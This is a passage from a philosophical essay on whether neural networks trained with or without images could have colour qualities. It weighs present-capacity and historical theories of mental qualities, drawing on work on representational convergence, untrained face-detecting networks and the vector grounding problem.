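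The effect depended on the text the model wrote. Adding "see" did not help when the researchers used embeddings taken before the model had written anything. Removing the sensory words from its continuations reduced the match, as did adding ten random visual words to the original captions. An apt description of a dish makes its embedding more like those of other dishes, but gives the model no access to the photograph. In another test, a prompt to imagine seeing raised accuracy from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent on questions about images. The model again had only captions, which another model had written from the images.

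Wang and colleagues were building on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their embeddings converge on a shared arrangement, whether they train on text, images or something else. If this were right, a text-only network might eventually have nearly the same geometry as a visual one. Results from 2026 support only a weaker version:

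- *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects the similarity scores for distortions. The evidence that the overall arrangements of language and vision models converge then largely disappears, but the evidence that they agree about near neighbours remains.
- *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cites work by Gröger and colleagues in which models increasingly agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about the distances between them.
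- *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend levels off in newer language models. In one example, a vision model matches a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches it with the same make of car in any pose.
- *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend does continue in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But language and vision models still match each other much less well than two models of the same kind do.

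Rosenthal ties each quality to its nearest neighbours, by which he means stimuli that a perceiver can only just tell apart. Agreement about neighbours among a thousand Wikipedia pictures need not be agreement about neighbours in his sense, since two rice dishes can be neighbours in that set and still be very easy to distinguish.

### Face detectors without training

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, studied face selectivity in networks that had received no training. They created 100 versions of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, with random weights, and showed each one grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. In the layer they concentrated on, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more strongly to faces than to the other pictures. At the threshold they used, one in a thousand,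 chance alone would produce about 43. The selected units also preferred faces in new sets of pictures. They responded no more strongly to scrambled faces than to other objects, so they were responding to the arrangement of a whole face, not just to an eye or a nose.

A random network does nothing with these responses, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on them to sort faces from other pictures. The classifier did almost as well with the face-selective units alone as with every unit in the layer. Only the classifier learned from labelled examples. As Clark argued about the senses, a later stage can't recover a difference that an earlier stage has lost, so the untrained network must already have been separating faces from other things.

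Training on images changed this selectivity but was not needed to create it. When Baek and colleagues trained the network on pictures without recognisable faces, the face-selective units became less selective and the classifier did worse. Training with many faces made the units more selective and improved the classifier, though fewer face-selective units remained.

The untrained networks are real examples of the fifth case, but only for selectivity. Nobody has found a random network with all the weights of a trained one, which would be at least as unlikely as Randoman. The pictures were grey, so the experiment doesn't show that colour selectivity arises in the same way. The design also had a history, since engineers had developed AlexNet's layers to recognise images. But they had not set any of the weights to respond to faces, and no face had ever affected those weights.

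## Whether training history could give a network mental qualities

The present-capacity view and the historical view disagree about the untrained face detectors, which have an ability that no training gave them. The two views also disagree about a network that has lost its image encoder, which was trained for a task it can no longer perform.

Neither view implies that any network has mental qualities. A digital camera registers red light differently from green light, but hardly anyone would say it has a reddish mental quality. Rosenthal defines mental qualities as psychological properties, so we can use a table of discriminations to tell which qualities something has only if that thing has psychological states. Whether a network has them is a separate and much harder question, and the verdicts below rest on the assumption that it can. The verdicts for the historical view also use its individual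 version, with training in place of a person's learning. The species version hardly applies, because the nearest thing a network has to ancestors is a series of earlier designs.

| Network | Present-capacity view | Historical view |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Frozen, still receives images** | Qualities for the colours it can tell apart | Colour qualities, if training selected its states for tracking colours |
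| **2. Encoder attached, only text arriving** | The same as network 1 | The same as network 1 |
| **3. Encoder removed after training on images** | No colour qualities | Colour qualities, if training selected the remaining states for tracking colours |
| **4. Trained on text alone** | No colour qualities | None, unless the colour vision of the people who wrote the text counts |
| **5. Weights match a trained network's by chance** | The same as the trained network | None until it has some training of its own |

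The two views can agree about the first two networks, because each network has both the training and the ability. The second network could still separate pictures if it received any. It is less clear which qualities its states have while it receives only text. If the typed word "tomato" put it into the same state as a red patch does, that state would have a reddish quality on either view, just as a grey banana can put a person into a slightly yellowish state.

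### A network without its encoder

Take a language model that trained further on pictures and text, so that its own weights changed, and suppose that engineers then detach the image encoder and the adapter. A present-capacity theorist can argue as follows:

1. A state has a colour quality only if states of that type enable their bearer, as it is now, to tell some coloured stimuli from others.
2. Coloured stimuli no longer affect this network, so none of its states enables it to tell them apart.
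3. So none of its states has a colour quality.

One reply is that the network has only lost a part, which someone could plug back in within minutes without changing the remaining weights. On this view, the network is like a person with a dense cataract, who plausibly keeps her colour qualities while she waits for a surgeon to replace the lens.

But if it is enough that someone could attach an encoder, far too many networks will qualify. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) mentions Flamingo, a system whose builders froze an existing language model's weights and trained a connection between the model and an image encoder. So a language model that has never processed images can become part of a system that tells colours apart, without any change to its weights. If possible attachments counted, the fourth network would already have colour qualities, and it would make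 no difference whether a network had lost its encoder or never had one.

The defender could insist on the original encoder. That would separate the third network from the fourth, but the original encoder is special only because the network used to have it. An engineer could just as well attach one with its outputs rearranged, so that green patches produced the states that red patches used to produce, and the network might make just as many discriminations. Preferring the old connection is an appeal to the past, as it is when choosing how to reconnect the eyes of Schmidt's patient.

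Another reply is that the network can still tell words apart. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "red" and "green" reach it as different tokens. But a person who reads the word "red" in black print sees black marks, and any qualities the network has because it can tell words apart would likewise be qualities for words rather than colors.

These qualities wouldn't even have the arrangement of colours. In Rosenthal's construction, C comes between A and D because they are connected by chains of lights in which the perceiver can barely tell neighbouring lights apart, or can't at all. Tokens form no such chains. The network receives "red" and "orange" as two separate items with nothing in between, and in principle it can tell any token from any other every time. A space based on these discriminations would put "red" no closer to "orange" than to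 "Tuesday". The network's embeddings may well put "red" near "orange", but that order comes from how people use the words, not from which words the network can tell apart.

Neither reply defeats the argument. The strongest objection is still that Schmidt's patient saw coloured spots after 22 years of blindness, which casts doubt on the first premise.

### What training selected

A historical theorist rejects that premise and argues from the network's past:

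1. During training, some of the network's states came to vary with the colours in pictures, and they persisted because this lowered the loss.
2. States that persist for this reason have the function of tracking colours.
3. A function can outlast the ability to perform it, as it does in a damaged pineal gland.
4. A state that has the function of tracking a colour has the corresponding colour quality.
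5. So the network's states keep their colour qualities after the encoder has gone.

The argument covers only states that remain after the image encoder is removed. In CLIP, the states that varied with the colours in pictures belonged to that encoder, so they are lost with it. The text encoder received only captions. The language model in the example is a better candidate, because the adapter's output reached its own layers and training adjusted them too.

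It is debatable whether lowering a training loss is selection of the kind that confers functions. Training differs from breeding in that there is usually one network, with no rivals to eliminate. The computer works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. But Shea and others also accept learning from feedback as a source of functions, since it keeps some responses because of their effects. Training seems to do the same. If a weight's value helps a state to track colour, and this lowers the loss, that partly explains why the weight ends up with that value.

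Coelho Mollo and Millière use this similarity to answer what they call the vector grounding problem. A language model computes with vectors, or lists of numbers, that training fits to patterns in text. The problem is whether any of these vectors is about anything outside text, regardless of how human readers interpret the output. It descends from a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about older AI systems. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters.

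The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions from teleosemantics. A system's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models meet both conditions. Their clearest example is preference tuning, a late stage of training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable and the others less so. States that carry information about the world persist because they help produce accurate answers, and an answer's accuracy depends on more than which words usually follow which.

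Coelho Mollo and Millière are more doubtful about CLIP, even though it was trained on pictures. CLIP's loss depended only on matching pictures with captions, and they see no obvious pressure on its states to track the world beyond what this task requires. In a later blog post about the paper, they add that a model that takes pixels as input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels.

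When a network is trained to match captions, a photograph of a ripe tomato is likely to have much the same caption in yellow lamplight as in daylight, although the pixels differ. A state that tracked the tomato's colour through changes of light could therefore lower the loss more than one that tracked only the pixels. By Neander's test, that state would represent the tomato's colour, because responding to the pixels was a means of responding to the tomato. But the loss measures agreement with what people write, and people call pale yellow wine white and purple onions red, so a network lowers its loss by matching this usage. If success in training sets the standard, its states have the function of tracking what people call white, which includes some things that are not white.

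Robots provide a better example. In a blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent models that train on images, language and records of a robot's movements together, so that some of their states persist because they help the robot act successfully. Suppose a robot learns to pick ripe tomatoes and leave green ones. Its colour states would persist because they sorted tomatoes well, not because of what anyone called the fruit. If someone later removed the robot's camera, its network would resemble Schmidt's patient more closely than any other network does.

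### Objections to grounding by selection

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure like preference tuning could determine whether a language model has meaning, when these models are already impressive without such tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output has little to do with whether a system's states are about anything. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any. This seems right, and it applies to qualities too, since a network could name colours very well without having any colour qualities.

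Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that citing selection history only adds another concept about grounding, and that concepts about grounding are not grounding. This is true of philosophers' descriptions of the history, but on a historical theory the history itself connects a state to the world, so the descriptions don't have to.

The conference talk abstract *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) accepts that representation depends on history but denies that systems linking text vectors with image vectors have the right kind of history. It also argues that matching structure between two vector spaces is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If so, a text-only network would not represent colours, let alone have colour qualities, merely because its colour space matched a visual network's.

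Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, suggests that the selection condition is too easy to meet. Engineers also tune PID controllers, simple devices that can hold a temperature steady, until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a device has states with content, because in their view a system can have such states without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

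But the less it takes to have content, the less plausible it is that content is enough for a mental quality. The word "red" on a tin of paint has the function of indicating red, but it has no reddish quality. Someone blind from birth can have thoughts about red without ever having been in a reddish state. Even Dretske, whose theory is close to the historical argument, held that inherited functions determine what experiences are like and that learning determines only the content of thoughts. If training is a kind of learning, then on his theory a trained network has at most thoughts about colours. A defender of the historical argument could instead compare the first stage of training to evolution, since it turns random weights into a working system, and compare only later tuning to learning. Both comparisons are loose, and Dretske's theory gives no obvious way to choose between them.

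The fourth step of the historical argument therefore requires a more specific function, that of going into different states in response to stimuli of different colours. Preference tuning on written answers doesn't provide it. A judge who prefers "Ripe tomatoes are usually red" to "Ripe tomatoes are usually blue" helps select states that carry information about tomatoes, but those states would work just as well in a network that had never received a picture.

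### Discriminations at second hand

The fourth network might still depend on other people's colour vision. Writers' ability to tell colours apart influenced what they wrote, and their writing shaped the network's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people depend on such chains too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because others have told them about it.

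This may explain how a network's states could be about red. It doesn't give the network the writers' ability to tell red from green, any more than reading about enriched uranium enables someone to identify a sample. A writer's children inherit genes that build cones and can then make their own discriminations, but the network inherits only a record of discriminations others made. On the present-capacity view, that record is plainly not enough for mental qualities. On the historical view, whether it is enough depends on what training selected the network's states for, and the obvious answer is predicting text.

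Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the network's proximate function, and argue that a network may also have ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting text. They cite Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal states recorded whether each square was empty or held a piece belonging to the current player or the opponent. When they changed the recorded owner of a square from the opponent to the current player, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Tracking the board made the next move easier to predict, so training selected states that tracked it, although the data contained no pictures of a board. Training on ordinary text might similarly select states that track colours.

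However, a description of a tomato does not determine its exact shade in the way that a list of moves determines where every piece is. People can tell apart far more colours than they have words for, so most of the differences they see never appear in their writing. If everyone called lights A, B and C "orange", no amount of text about orange lights would select states for telling A from C. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect this kind of training to give states functions beyond text only in limited domains.

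Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few colour words, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue, to see whether the models could learn to map such words to colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention this task and say that success at it depends on how the world is. But the numbers already distinguish the colours before the model receives them, as hex codes do. Training on such a task might select states for carrying information about colours, but not for responding to coloured light.

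### Copies and coincidences

Most networks that people use are copies. A company trains one set of weights and runs it on many machines, most of which may have taken no part in the training. If a network had to go through training itself to have functions, then on the historical view nearly all of these copies would lack them.

A copy of a trained network can inherit functions from the original's training without being trained itself. No individual heart has gone through natural selection either, but each inherits its function along with the genes that build it. Copying a file of weights also passes on what selection has produced, but faster and more exactly. If the original's training had ended with different weights, the copy would have had those weights too.

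Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a network for which this is not true. In their Swamp LLM (for "large language model") case, one model is trained in the usual way, and another starts with random weights that happen to be identical to the first model's final ones. They conclude that the second model's states represent nothing, because without a history there is no objective basis for counting some of its outputs as correct and others as incorrect. Even a little further training would begin to change this. The two models match by accident, as Swampman and Davidson do, whereas a copied network matches its original because someone copied it. On the present-capacity view, the original, the copy and the chance duplicate all have the same qualities, provided that they have the same connections to a camera.

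In another of their cases, Lucky Pre-Training, a model learns to predict text but skips preference tuning, and by coincidence ends up with the weights of a model that had both. They think that its states could have whatever content text prediction can provide, but not the content that the other model gets from preference tuning. A visual version of this case separates the two views of qualities. Suppose that a network trains only on grey pictures and, by luck, ends up with the weights of a network that trained on coloured ones. When it first receives coloured pictures, it separates them just as the other network does. Both networks have the same colour qualities on the present-capacity view, but on the historical view the first could have qualities for light and dark and none for red and green.

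Nobody will ever see luck on that scale, but the untrained face detectors are a modest real example. On the historical view, the classifier that learned to sort faces from other pictures has a function, but the random units it relies on have none, unless they acquired one when the classifier began to use them.

### Qualities from a network's own similarities

Demin and colleagues propose a definition of sentience that engineers could use to build or avoid sentient systems. One part of it says what makes a sensory signal qualitative:

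- The signal is immediately available for the system to reflect on and act on.
- It reflects the system's own state and not someone else's.
- It has a place in a well-defined similarity structure, which represents how similar it is to every other signal of the same sense.

They give the example of a system that detects a sharp pain but has no idea whether the pain is more like a dull pain, an itch or the stroke of a feather. This, they argue, is not the kind of feeling that people know and care about. (For sentience, they also require signals that the system can't simply dismiss, much as two equal lines can go on looking unequal after someone has measured them.)

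Neural networks already have something like the third feature, because one can measure the distance between any two patterns of activity in a layer. Demin and colleagues suggest providing the first feature by passing a signal's location in the similarity structure to the part of the system that reasons and decides, so that this part receives more than a label such as "red".

Their definition contains no condition about history. They suggest that sentience evolved to help animals distinguish appearance from reality, but that is a claim about its cause. A chance duplicate of a qualifying system would also qualify, so they assume that a system's present features fix its qualities. Their proposal is still closer to the purely relational view than to Rosenthal's, because it defines qualities by the similarities among signals, not by which stimuli the signals help the system tell apart. The signals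 must be the system's own sensory signals, which rules out the fourth network. This presumably rules out the third network too, since it no longer has sensory signals of its own.

Different ways of measuring distance inside a network can give different answers, a problem that Rosenthal's method avoids. Suppose that three states have the embeddings (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 1). The first state is closer to the third in straight-line distance (1 unit, against 2 to the second), but closer to the second in cosine similarity (1, the highest possible, against about 0.71 for the third). Demin and colleagues allow any measure that suits the structure. But if similarity is to fix qualities, there has to be a fact about which measure that is. The natural place to look for it is in how the rest of the system responds to the states, which leads back to what the system can discriminate.

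### History as evidence

A network's history can also affect how good its behaviour is as evidence of its mental qualities, even if history plays no part in fixing those qualities. Suppose a colour-blind man passes a colour vision test because he has memorised the answers. Memorising them didn't make him colour-blind, but it makes his score worthless as evidence about his colour vision. The examiner should test him again with pictures he hasn't seen.

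*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses arguments that use facts about how a language model came to be, or how it produces its output, to cast doubt on whether it has a mind. In some of these arguments, the facts make it unnecessary to suppose that the model has mental states. For example, a model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences would produce similar descriptions whether or not it had experiences itself. Other arguments use the facts to rule out a mental state, on the grounds that the state requires a kind of past that the model lacks.

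The historical view of mental qualities would support the argument that a network has no colour qualities because training never selected its states for tracking colours. Grzankowski and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a particular history is necessary, because cognitive scientists can rarely say what is necessary for what. The cases of Swampman and Peters's first mother make that claim harder to defend for mental qualities.

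A superfluity argument works only if explaining a model's behavior by its training competes with explaining it by a mind, and is the better explanation. Often the two don't compete. A model may have to reason to predict the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", so being trained to predict words doesn't show that it can't reason. But Grzankowski and colleagues accept that reports of experience are different. Training on human reports plausibly explains a model's own reports completely, and this explanation competes with the claim that the model is conscious.

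Suppose that, before removing the third network's encoder, engineers saved the numbers that its adapter produced for a red patch and a green one. If they now fed these numbers to the network, it might output "red" and "green", much as Schmidt's patient described the colours of her spots. These outputs would show that the network can still distinguish the two sets of numbers. If it also described the red as warm and vivid, that would be almost no evidence that the network experienced colour, because it could have learned the phrase from human writing. The patient's descriptions deserve much more weight because she learned her colour words while she could see and belongs to a species whose members generally have experiences.

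A discrimination test is harder to pass by repeating descriptions from the training data. If a network can tell apart two coloured patches that it has never received before, no remembered description explains its success. The experimenter should still check the network's history to make sure that the patches weren't in the training data. Long training on coloured pictures is also a good reason to expect that a network can tell colours apart. On the present-capacity view, history has no further bearing on which qualities the network has, and the experimenter can set that expectation aside once she has the results. On the historical view, two networks could give identical results and still differ in their qualities, so she would also have to look at how each was trained.
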